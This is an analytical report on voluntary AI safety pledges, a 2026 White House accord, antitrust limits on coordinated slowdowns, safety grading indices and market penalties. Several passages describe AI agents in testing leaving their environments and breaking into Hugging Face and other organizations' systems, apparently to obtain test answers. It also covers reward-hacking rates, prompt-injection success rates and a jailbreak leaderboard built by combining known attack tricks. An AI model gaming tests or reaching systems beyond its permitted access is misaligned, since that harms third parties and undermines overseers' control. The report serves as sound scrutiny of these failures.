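At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a policy setting thresholds for intolerable risk and explaining how the company would stay below them. The policies were due before the next major summit, in Paris in February 2025. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The signatories included Zhipu AI of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, so the pledge covered some developers that American state laws may not.

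Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted 12 published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* in March 2025, a month after the deadline. Mistral and Zhipu AI were among the signatories not on its list. xAI had published only a draft. It promised to revise the draft within three months but missed that deadline too.

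The Seoul pledge was easier to check than the White House commitments because it set a deadline for companies to publish a policy. But counting the published policies doesn't measure how strict they are, and a company could meet the deadline with a policy that would never require it to stop developing or deploying a model.

### The retreat from pause pledges

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models, or delay their release, if its models became dangerous faster than its safeguards improved. A promise to pause is especially hard to keep, because a company that stops may fall behind its competitors.

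The policy did affect Anthropic's decisions. In May 2025 the company added stronger security and stricter filters to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or similar weapon. But it released the model the same day, so this did not test whether it would accept a long delay.

Version 3.0 of the policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic promised instead to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a plan for improving its safeguards.

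Anthropic's main reason was that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. It also pointed out that tests for dangerous abilities often gave unclear results, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a company could hardly achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone.

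These reasons are plausible, and the first follows directly from the prisoner's dilemma. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and the pledge was supposed to hold despite them. Anthropic stopped holding to it before it had required a long pause.

Other companies also retreated. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports on the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute's set of grades. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause at specified levels of danger, and called this "moving the goalposts". The reviewers named in the article share the institute's worries about advanced AI, but the companies' published policies support the finding. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI gave itself the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system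 without comparable safeguards.

Each of these companies could openly replace its promise by publishing a new version. Rivals therefore learned little from the original pledges about what a company would do once a pause became expensive.

### Why a conditional promise may last longer

A promise to pause only if rivals do the same commits a company to less than an unconditional promise, since the company can continue whenever a rival does. But it may be easier to keep, because the company doesn't have to pause while a rival overtakes it.

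A conditional promise also gives the rival a reason to be careful, as the earlier prisoner's dilemma shows. Suppose A promises to be careful whatever happens. B then gets 4 points from going fast and 3 from being careful, so A's promise gives B no reason to hold back. Now suppose A promises to be careful only as long as B is. If B goes fast, A soon does too, and B ends up with 2 points instead of the 3 it would get if both stayed careful.

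This works only if A notices quickly. If A needs a fraction *t* of the race to find out, B gets 4 points for that part and 2 for the rest, or

4*t* + 2(1 − *t*) = 2 + 2*t*

That is less than 3 only if *t* is below one half. Slow detection makes the condition useless as a deterrent.

Conditional promises have another weakness. If every developer promises to pause once the others do, they can all keep racing without breaking their word. One developer has to pause first, or they all have to commit together, as the teams did in the simulations by Han and colleagues.

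The condition in Anthropic's policy also concerns the company's own lead rather than its rivals' conduct. This has some logic, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model a leader can sometimes gain by slowing down even if its rival never does. But in a close race nobody has a significant lead, so the condition releases the company from its promise when the temptation to cut safety is greatest.

### The accord of September 2026

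On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control:

| Layer | What each company should do | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models during training and deployment, and ensure they don't hack or access other systems in unintended ways | What counts as a "robust" control |
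| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Whether the team can stop a training run |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Who qualifies, and what they may examine |
| Board committee | Receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes problems | Whether anyone outside the company sees the reports |

The accord sets no penalty for a company that does none of this. It also does not require companies to publish their audits, so customers might never hear of a damning one.

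In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin, who used to negotiate security agreements with companies for the US government, examines the pact's wording. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" put the four layers in place. Martin argues that government lawyers would strike out both words because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. He finds "will" only in a promise to meet regularly and set standards.

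This reading is slightly too harsh, because the companies did commit themselves. CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* quotes a later sentence, "each of our companies are committed to doing this". But the duties are defined so loosely that a breach would be hard to prove.

The pledges became a little more definite on 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) describes these as firm deadlines and adds that the companies must draft plans for cybersecurity and biosecurity. But in the White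 House statement, the companies only "aim to" hold the first meeting of the board committee by the end of January.

The accord covers a wide range of activities but few companies. It applies during training, which the EU's AI Act may not reach, and it deals directly with models that break into other systems. But Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord, and neither did any company outside the United States.

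### What supporters and critics make of it

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a "significant positive step" because the leaders of every major American lab had agreed to several layers of audits and reviews, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Amodei called it a way "to win safely", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026).

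The best argument for the accord is probably its speed. If the companies meet their first deadline, they will have outside auditors about three months after signing, and a year before Illinois begins to require them. The text also allows the four layers to be made law later. Lawmakers could then build on arrangements companies had already tried, and a company that had already hired an auditor would have less reason to oppose a law requiring one.

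Critics doubt that the audits will mean much. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety". Business Standard notes that it has no common auditor or testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that a company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or exclude the most serious risks from the audit, and still claim to have kept its promise. The gap she describes is real, though she runs a company that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter standards.

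The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, noticed a larger omission. The accord contains nothing about slowing down, although several signatories had endorsed that idea only two weeks earlier, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Martin similarly argues that nothing in the accord changes the companies' commercial incentives.

The experience of 2023 also gives reason to doubt the accord. Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges be precise, suit each company's role and allow the public to check them, for example through a report six months later on what each company had done. The accord is not precise and does not allow public checking, and Martin considers it less detailed than the 2023 pledge. Ben Buchanan, who helped write that pledge, told Sanger (2026) in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that the Biden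 administration knew pledges alone would not be enough, so it followed them with an executive order. Trump later revoked that order.

Trump said the companies would "be policing each other", but the accord gives no company the right to inspect another. Under INPO, the nuclear industry's scheme, companies did inspect one another's plants, and a regulator backed them.

### Could a broken pledge count as deception?

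The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. The FTC has long applied this rule to companies that break their own privacy policies, even though no law required them to make those promises. A developer that advertised an independent audit of its models but never had one could face the same charge.

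Other cases would be harder. A forecast or hope that turns out wrong is not necessarily deceptive, so a company could argue that "should" described an aspiration. A company that openly withdraws a pledge, as Anthropic did, has not misled anyone about its current policy. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, who may care more about price and performance. The deadlines agreed in December would help, because a claim to have hired an auditor by a certain date is either true or false.

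The remedy for a first offence is usually mild. The FTC can order a company to stop the deception, and such orders often last 20 years and require outside assessments. In most cases it cannot fine a company until the company has violated an order, and in 2021 the Supreme Court limited its power to recover customers' money. Penalties for violating an order can be very large. In 2011 Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and the resulting order took effect in 2012. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year. A company that breaks an AI pledge could therefore face a large fine, but perhaps only after several years and a second offence.

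The FTC has opened an investigation of leading AI companies for possibly unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the administration's AI task force, which is studying how existing liability laws apply to AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that the task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The investigation could give pledges some legal force, though it concerns a wave of break-ins by AI agents more than any particular promise. Whether the FTC applies the deception rule to the accord may depend on how much the administration wants to enforce a document it has praised as self-policing.

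### Embedded evaluators

When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, he also promised that Anthropic would have outside evaluators work inside the company permanently, a commitment that did not depend on a law. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed and said OpenAI would match it. Musk posted "Dario is right", but the reports of his reply mention no matching promise from xAI.

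Anthropic sought reciprocity by letting in evaluators and inviting its rivals to follow. Letting in evaluators doesn't slow development much, so Anthropic would not have fallen far behind if nobody had responded. A unilateral pause could have put it much further behind.

If the evaluators can report what they find, they could also make later, more demanding promises easier to keep. An auditor who visits once a year may not discover a skipped test until months later, while an evaluator who works alongside the developers could notice within days. In the earlier formula, faster detection lowers *t*, the share of the race during which a rival can cheat unnoticed.

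Evaluators who report only to the company that hosts them would tell its rivals nothing. For the arrangement to support restraint on both sides, Anthropic and OpenAI would have to let the evaluators tell outsiders whether each company was keeping its promises, without revealing its research. The evaluators would also need protection from being fired for unwelcome findings.

The published wording of the 29 September accord provides for an "auditor or evaluator" to assess the controls, but gives them no permanent place inside the company and no right to speak publicly. Sanger writes that the accord includes a commitment to embed outside experts who can blow the whistle, but embedded evaluators are a separate promise by two companies.

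### What antitrust law allows

Amodei also proposed that companies coordinate on the pace of progress, which is legally much riskier. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models by six months, customers would have fewer products to choose from and both companies might be able to charge more. A court could treat this like a cartel's agreement to limit output, which can bring criminal penalties and lawsuits for three times the damage.

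A good motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from quoting prices until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Courts would reject the same argument from an AI company that defended a joint slowdown on safety grounds.

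Even a public offer to coordinate can create antitrust risk. In 2010 the FTC accused the truck rental company U-Haul of illegally inviting a competitor to raise prices, partly through remarks its chief executive made on a call with investors. A developer that announces "we will slow down if our rivals do" is making a somewhat similar offer, but about safety instead of price. No court has decided whether that difference matters, but lawyers may well advise companies to keep such pledges vague, which would make the pledges less useful to rivals.

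Much cooperation on safety is still lawful. Each company can decide on its own to be careful. Competitors can usually share test methods, warn each other about attacks and develop common standards, as long as they don't use this work as a cover for limiting supply or excluding rivals. The accord's regular meetings would probably be acceptable on those terms. But Trump's signature does not exempt the companies from antitrust law, so they could not safely use the meetings to agree on release dates.

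Antitrust law can also protect safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. AI companies could face a similar case if they used a shared standard to discourage each other from exceeding it.

A group that wants to coordinate on pace can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a plan, but the answer doesn't bind courts or private plaintiffs. Congress could pass an antitrust exemption, which would need safeguards against companies using safety as an excuse to protect their profits. Ferguson has warned that companies may use safety concerns to win rules that keep out competitors. Companies may also lobby together for a law that slows all of them, which would make an agreement among themselves unnecessary. Amodei considered regulating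 every American frontier developer the most effective way to slow the pace.

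## Public safety grades, and who acts on them

A company that breaks a pledge suffers little unless outsiders notice and somebody reacts. Several organizations now grade AI developers on safety, so that customers, employees and investors can compare developers without reading hundreds of pages of technical documents. In the compliance condition, such grades can raise *p*₂, but they have less influence on R, the size of the reputational penalty. Graders can't fine anyone or cancel a contract, so R depends on who acts on the grades and how much the company needs those people.

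### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), one of the broadest of these schemes, grades nine companies from the United States, China and France. The institute published the first edition in November 2024 and the fourth in July 2026.

The institute's staff choose 37 indicators, or specific things to check, and sort them into six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | What they include | Best grade in 2026 |
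|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, access for outside testers | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Scores on safety benchmarks, past incidents, military use | B− |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Whether measurable thresholds trigger specific precautions | B− |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure, protection of whistleblowers | B |
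| Information sharing | 10 | Incident reports, signed pledges, positions on AI laws | B+ |

The staff then collect evidence from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. For the 2026 edition they also sent each company a survey of 35 questions. On 3 June they passed everything to seven reviewers, most of them professors or experts in AI governance. Each reviewer graded only the domains they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's score in a domain is the average of the reviewers' grades, with 4 points for an A, 3 for a B and so on. Its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

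| Company | Score | Grade | Previous grade (late 2025) | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | Yes |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | D− | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | D | No |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | Not graded | No |

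Small differences in this table mean little. If all seven reviewers had graded a domain and one had graded OpenAI a full letter higher there, OpenAI's overall score would have risen by about 0.02, roughly what it needed for a C+. (One passage of the index calls OpenAI's grade a C+.) The gap of more than two points between Anthropic and Mistral is much harder to attribute to chance.

The reviewers' written findings are more informative than the letter grades. They reported that no company had run controlled trials to measure how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using a model widely for some time before outside testers finished their work. OpenAI's leaders can also overrule its internal safety advisers. The reviewers could not tell who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' consent.

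### Objections to the grades

The institute relies mainly on what companies publish or tell it, and concedes that it can't verify their claims. A secretive company with good precautions may therefore score worse than an open one with mediocre precautions. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Their answers probably raised their scores by giving the institute more evidence, but companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to answer.

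Mistral, which came last, objects that the index suits only closed models, which customers use through the developer's own service. Mistral publishes many open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. According to Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, the company told the news agency AFP that the index penalizes such models because the businesses that use them decide how to adapt them and can build the safety controls they need. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that Mistral had not answered the questionnaire, though his staff had contacted it many times.

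Mistral has a point about some indicators. A developer can't run filters or monitor misuse on someone else's computer. But Mistral could publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and test its models before release whether or not they are open. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai also publish many open-weight models, and all three scored slightly higher. Openness arguably makes testing before release more important, since a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Developers may also invest less in safety when they leave it to the businesses that adapt their models, as in the theoretical model by Laufer and colleagues.

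Later tests partly support both sides. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how AI models behave when they act on their own. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. That fits the claim that customers need to add their own protections, but it also means that customers who don't add them get a less safe product.

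Another objection is that two of the indicators reflect the institute's own activities, which include its campaign against superintelligence. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for superintelligence to be prohibited until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. If reviewers weighted the ten indicators in that domain equally, these two would make up a thirtieth of the overall score, or at most 0.13 points. Removing them could raise xAI above a failing grade but would leave Mistral far behind the leaders.

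The institute's views probably matter more in its choice of domains and reviewers. Existential safety counts for a sixth of the score, so a company that considers existential risks remote will do badly however well it handles ordinary ones. The institute also picks the reviewers and keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. But it publishes the evidence it gave them, which lets critics check the facts behind a grade.

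### Has a grade changed what a company does?

Meta is the most promising case. It rose from sixth place to fourth, and the reviewers credited it with a more detailed safety framework and more testing. They also noticed a change of attitude after the company reshuffled its leadership. But laws in California and the EU gave Meta another reason to act, and the index links the new frameworks at Meta and several other companies to approaching legal deadlines. It gives no evidence that Meta acted because of an earlier grade.

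xAI went the other way. It fell from fourth place to seventh and, for the first time since the first edition, did not answer the survey. Part of the fall may come from two indicators that the institute added in 2026, on safety incidents and military use. The reviewers gave xAI an F for current harms and cited reports that its chatbot, Grok, had produced sexual images of real people, including minors. Its previous D had evidently not persuaded it to cooperate more closely with the people grading it.

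Mistral was no more receptive. In September 2026, less than three months after it came last, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the American debate on AI safety a cover for his rivals' "negligence" and said Mistral would not slow down (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). Even the top-graded companies weakened their pause pledges between editions.

The index does seem to make more information public. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblower policy, but Meta and Google DeepMind shared some details of theirs through the survey or in related documents. This is a modest achievement, but it could matter to an employee deciding whether to report a danger.

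### Testing the models themselves

FAR.AI, an American research nonprofit, directly tests how well models' safeguards work, which an index of company practices can't show. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four leading models by how much it would cost an attacker to get past their safeguards and obtain help with chemical, biological, cyber or similar attacks.

FAR.AI's researchers collected more than 60 publicly known tricks for defeating safeguards and built software that combines them. According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), they tried 1,000 random combinations on each model and another 500 that experts had helped to put together. They counted a combination as a "universal jailbreak" if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area of risk. They then estimated what an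 attacker with the same software would spend to find one:

| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 249 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 448 | $58 |

Google's result shows that a company's safety paperwork can be a poor guide to how safe its product is. The AI Safety Index gave Google DeepMind the same grade for risk assessment as Anthropic and OpenAI, but bypassing its model's safeguards cost less than $300. An attacker can try another model when one refuses, so the public's protection depends heavily on the weakest capable model that an attacker can reach.

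FAR.AI's researchers tested only a selection of attacks, so a model that withstood them may still fail against a more skilled attacker. The leaderboard also covers only deliberate misuse, not whether a developer could lose control of a model or what the developer does with models it hasn't released. Attackers can also use a public ranking to choose which model to try first, although anyone could find that out for $58.

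This kind of test gives a company specific faults to fix, and some companies have fixed them. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), FAR.AI says that it found serious weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to reduce the risks, though this is FAR.AI's own account of its influence. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) repeated a different test to see whether new models would still try to talk people into things like joining extremist groups. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models now almost always refused, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly every request.

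Results can also change quickly. A later Grok model came third in *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a ranking by the security company F5. F5 uses different tests from FAR.AI, so this doesn't prove that xAI fixed the faults FAR.AI had found, but it is a reason not to assume that Grok's safeguards stayed weak.

### What bad news costs companies in other markets

Restaurants offer some of the best evidence that customers respond to grades. In 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a card with an A, B or C for hygiene, based on an inspector's score out of 100. Some cities in the county made restaurants display the card, while others at first let them choose. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used these differences and the restaurants' tax records to estimate the effect on revenue. An A raised revenue by about 5.7%, a B raised it by 0.7%, and a C lowered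 it by about 1%. Average hygiene scores rose by about 5%.

Jin and Leslie also estimated that the cards reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by about 20%, but this finding has not held up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) showed that a very large salmonella outbreak had raised admissions across southern California shortly before the cards arrived. Admissions then also fell in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. Customers evidently used the cards, and restaurants got better scores, but it is much less certain that fewer people fell ill as a result. Similarly, a rise in AI safety grades would not by itself prove that AI had become safer.

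Financial misreporting carries some of the heaviest reputational penalties. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied 585 American companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission had pursued for misreporting between 1978 and 2002. They measured how far each company's market value fell when the news came out, then subtracted the value that false accounts had added and the cost of fines and lawsuits. They attributed the rest to lost reputation, meaning that investors expected lower sales or higher costs because people no longer trusted the company.

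On average, a company that had inflated its value by $100 million lost that amount, about $36 million more in legal penalties, and about $271 million from damage to its reputation, more than seven times the legal penalties. The reputational figure is what remains after subtracting the other losses, so it may include some losses from bad news about the business that had nothing to do with trust.

The result for pollution was very different. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) examined 478 violations by listed companies between 1980 and 2000. Share prices fell when the violations became known, but only by about as much as the companies could expect to pay in fines, damages and clean-up costs, so there was little sign of an additional loss of reputation.

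A likely explanation is that people react most strongly when they could be the next victims. An investor who reads about false accounts sells her shares to protect herself, and a diner avoids a dirty restaurant for the same reason. Someone who lives downstream from a polluting factory may have no business to withdraw, because he never bought from the company. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) found the same pattern among British financial firms. Those that had wronged their customers or investors suffered reputational losses averaging around nine times the fine, while those that had wronged outsiders suffered no such loss.

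### Customers

If AI follows this pattern, customers will punish developers for failures the customers experience themselves. Gray Swan's tracker includes two such failures. One is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to look successful without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The other is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Attackers succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and against an open model from Nvidia 94.3% of the time. A business that lets AI handle its accounts has reason to care about both failure rates, which gives developers a reason to lower them.

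A customer has much less reason to act on FAR.AI's results. If a terrorist uses Grok to plan an attack, the victims will probably be people who have never used Grok. Stronger safeguards can even annoy customers by blocking harmless requests.

Loss of control doesn't fit neatly into either group. It could harm everyone, including the developer's customers, but a customer can't protect herself by switching companies. If one customer out of ten million leaves, she gives up a product she likes and the risk stays almost the same. So for the worst risks, customers may behave much like strangers.

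When a chatbot harms a user, the user's family has a more direct grievance. Several families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they say a chatbot encouraged. Reputation and the law may work together in these cases, because each lawsuit is also a warning to other families.

### Staff

Employees know more about a developer's precautions than any grader, and a frontier developer would struggle to replace its best researchers. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. These employees acted on behalf of strangers, which customers seldom do. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons.

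They can also act fast. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to sign agreements never to criticize the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Within about a week, OpenAI promised to release them from these terms.

But employees don't always push for caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. He was back within days. Many employees also own shares in their company, so a slower pace could cost them a lot of money. Google dropped its promise about weapons in 2025, despite the earlier employee protest.

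A single resignation puts less pressure on a company than a threat to leave made by many employees together, which is most powerful when they have somewhere else to go. Zvi's *AI #195* reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and that he later pledged to donate his equity in the company. His departure drew attention to the risk, but a company with many applicants can usually fill one post.

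Developers can also make it harder for staff to speak out. The AI Safety Index's reviewers criticized Meta for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from disparaging the company, and found that several companies did not treat whistleblowers in line with their own written policies.

### Investors and insurers

Investors could penalise frontier developers heavily, because these companies need enormous sums for chips and data centres. But investors profit if their company wins the race, and they can lose only what they put in, so a low grade for existential safety gives them little financial reason to sell unless they expect a lawsuit, a new regulation or a loss of customers to follow.

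Anthropic's stock market listing in late 2026 may change this somewhat. Researchers will be able to see how its share price moves after an incident, as Karpoff and colleagues did for other companies. More importantly, a listed company that misleads investors about its safety has wronged its own shareholders, the group whose reactions were so costly in the study of false accounts. They could also sue. This gives a company a reason to describe its precautions honestly, but not necessarily to have good ones, because it can openly tell investors that it takes large risks without deceiving them.

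Insurers are different because they can end up paying for harm to strangers. Suppose a test costs $5 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion claim by one percentage point. The test saves $10 million in claims on average, so the insurer could offer a discount of up to that amount to a developer that runs it. Any discount above $5 million would more than cover the cost of the test, even if no customer had heard of the risk.

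For this to work, courts have to hold developers responsible and developers have to buy insurance. No American law requires developers to buy it, whereas owners of nuclear reactors must carry cover. Insurers also find AI risk hard to price because they have few past claims to learn from. Starting in January 2026, a company that writes standard insurance contracts in the United States offered insurers new clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. An exclusion leaves the developer or its business customers to bear the loss, but it doesn't reward anyone for being careful. No insurer could pay for a catastrophe costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

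### Governments as buyers

A government doesn't need a new law to stop buying from a careless developer, but it can also use its purchasing power to punish a developer for being careful. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and lost a contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon also labelled the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately.

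Anthropic gained some public goodwill, and within days its Claude app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. The users who switched were punishing a rival for something that might never affect them, so the pattern from other markets has exceptions. But the app is free to download, and a brief surge doesn't show that users will keep paying for a product because they approve of its maker.

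The dispute did not settle Anthropic's reputation either. Krishan (2026) points out in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that Anthropic, which topped the index, also faced questions over whether the American military had used its technology in an attack that killed about 120 girls at a school in Iran. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system. The index's reviewers criticized the company's "questionable military engagements" but still gave it the best grade for current harms. Someone who cares mainly about military use would learn little from Anthropic's overall C+.

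European governments also have priorities besides safety. Mistral's three-year contract with the French defence ministry became known in March 2026, before the index first graded the company. Mistral appeals to such buyers partly because it is European. The Insider's *ИИ Mistral, которому Европа доверяет как альтернативе американскому, провалил тест на устойчивость* describes an Estonian study of how well 60 models resist Russian propaganda, in which Mistral's best model came 47th. The director of the institute that ran the study said many government and security bodies have to use open models to keep their data confidential. A ministry that has to use open models can't easily switch to Anthropic, even for a better safety grade.

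A government could still set a minimum for all its suppliers. FAR.AI proposes that public buyers require models to withstand a standard set of known attacks, which developers could achieve with defences that some of them already use. Under this rule, Google and xAI would have had to strengthen the models FAR.AI tested before selling them to that government. A ministry buying a model wouldn't need to be a potential victim itself or follow news about AI safety, because the contract would already specify what its officials should do about a failing score.

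## The agent break-ins of summer 2026 and the three kinds of response

In the summer of 2026, several developers received much worse publicity than a low safety grade would bring. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, broke into other organizations' computers while OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were testing them. Companies, regulators and governments all responded to the same events, so it is possible to compare how fast each acted and the consequences for the developers.

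### Who disclosed what

OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack with their usual safeguards reduced. The agents got out of the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, apparently to find the answers to the test. They downloaded four private collections of code, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026).

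Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself. It told the public and the police on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July. It discovered its own role on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI told the public the next day.

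The news led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its test runs. It found six runs, the first in April, in which its Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had given it to them. When Anthropic published this on 30 July, it had made contact with two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

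On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported 19 unauthorized actions in its own tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Punto Informatico reports that Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, later also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta.

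OpenAI admitted in its technical report of 26 August that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published an outside analysis the same day, but Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July. In November, a lawsuit by California revealed that OpenAI had told state investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times. It had made only 27 of these cases public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which relays a report by NBC News. Not all of the cases were cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

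### The responses, day by day

The table counts days from 20 July, when OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

| Day | Response | Cost to the developer | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (21 July) | OpenAI announces tighter controls on its research systems | Slower research | Yes |
| 3 (23 July) | Anthropic stops its hacking tests | Delayed tests | Yes |
| 11 (31 July) | The European Commission says it is in talks with both companies | Staff time | None visible |
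| 15 (4 August) | Fifteen state attorneys general tell OpenAI to keep its records | Legal work | OpenAI must preserve evidence |
| 18 (7 August) | OpenAI slows work on Astra, its next major model | Risk of a later release | Yes, because of a separate finding |
| 29 (18 August) | OpenAI announces a two-week training pause and keeps its largest run on hold | Lost training time, extra computing | Yes |
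| 42 (31 August) | Anthropic reveals that it paused some training for several weeks | Lost training time | Yes |
| 67 (25 September) | The United States and China agree to set up an incident channel | None | None |
| 67 (25 September) | By this date, OpenAI has announced a further pause in work with its most capable models | Lost training time | Yes |
| 70 (28 September) | The press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Lost sales | Yes |
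| 72 (30 September) | An FTC official confirms a probe of leading AI companies | Legal work | None visible |
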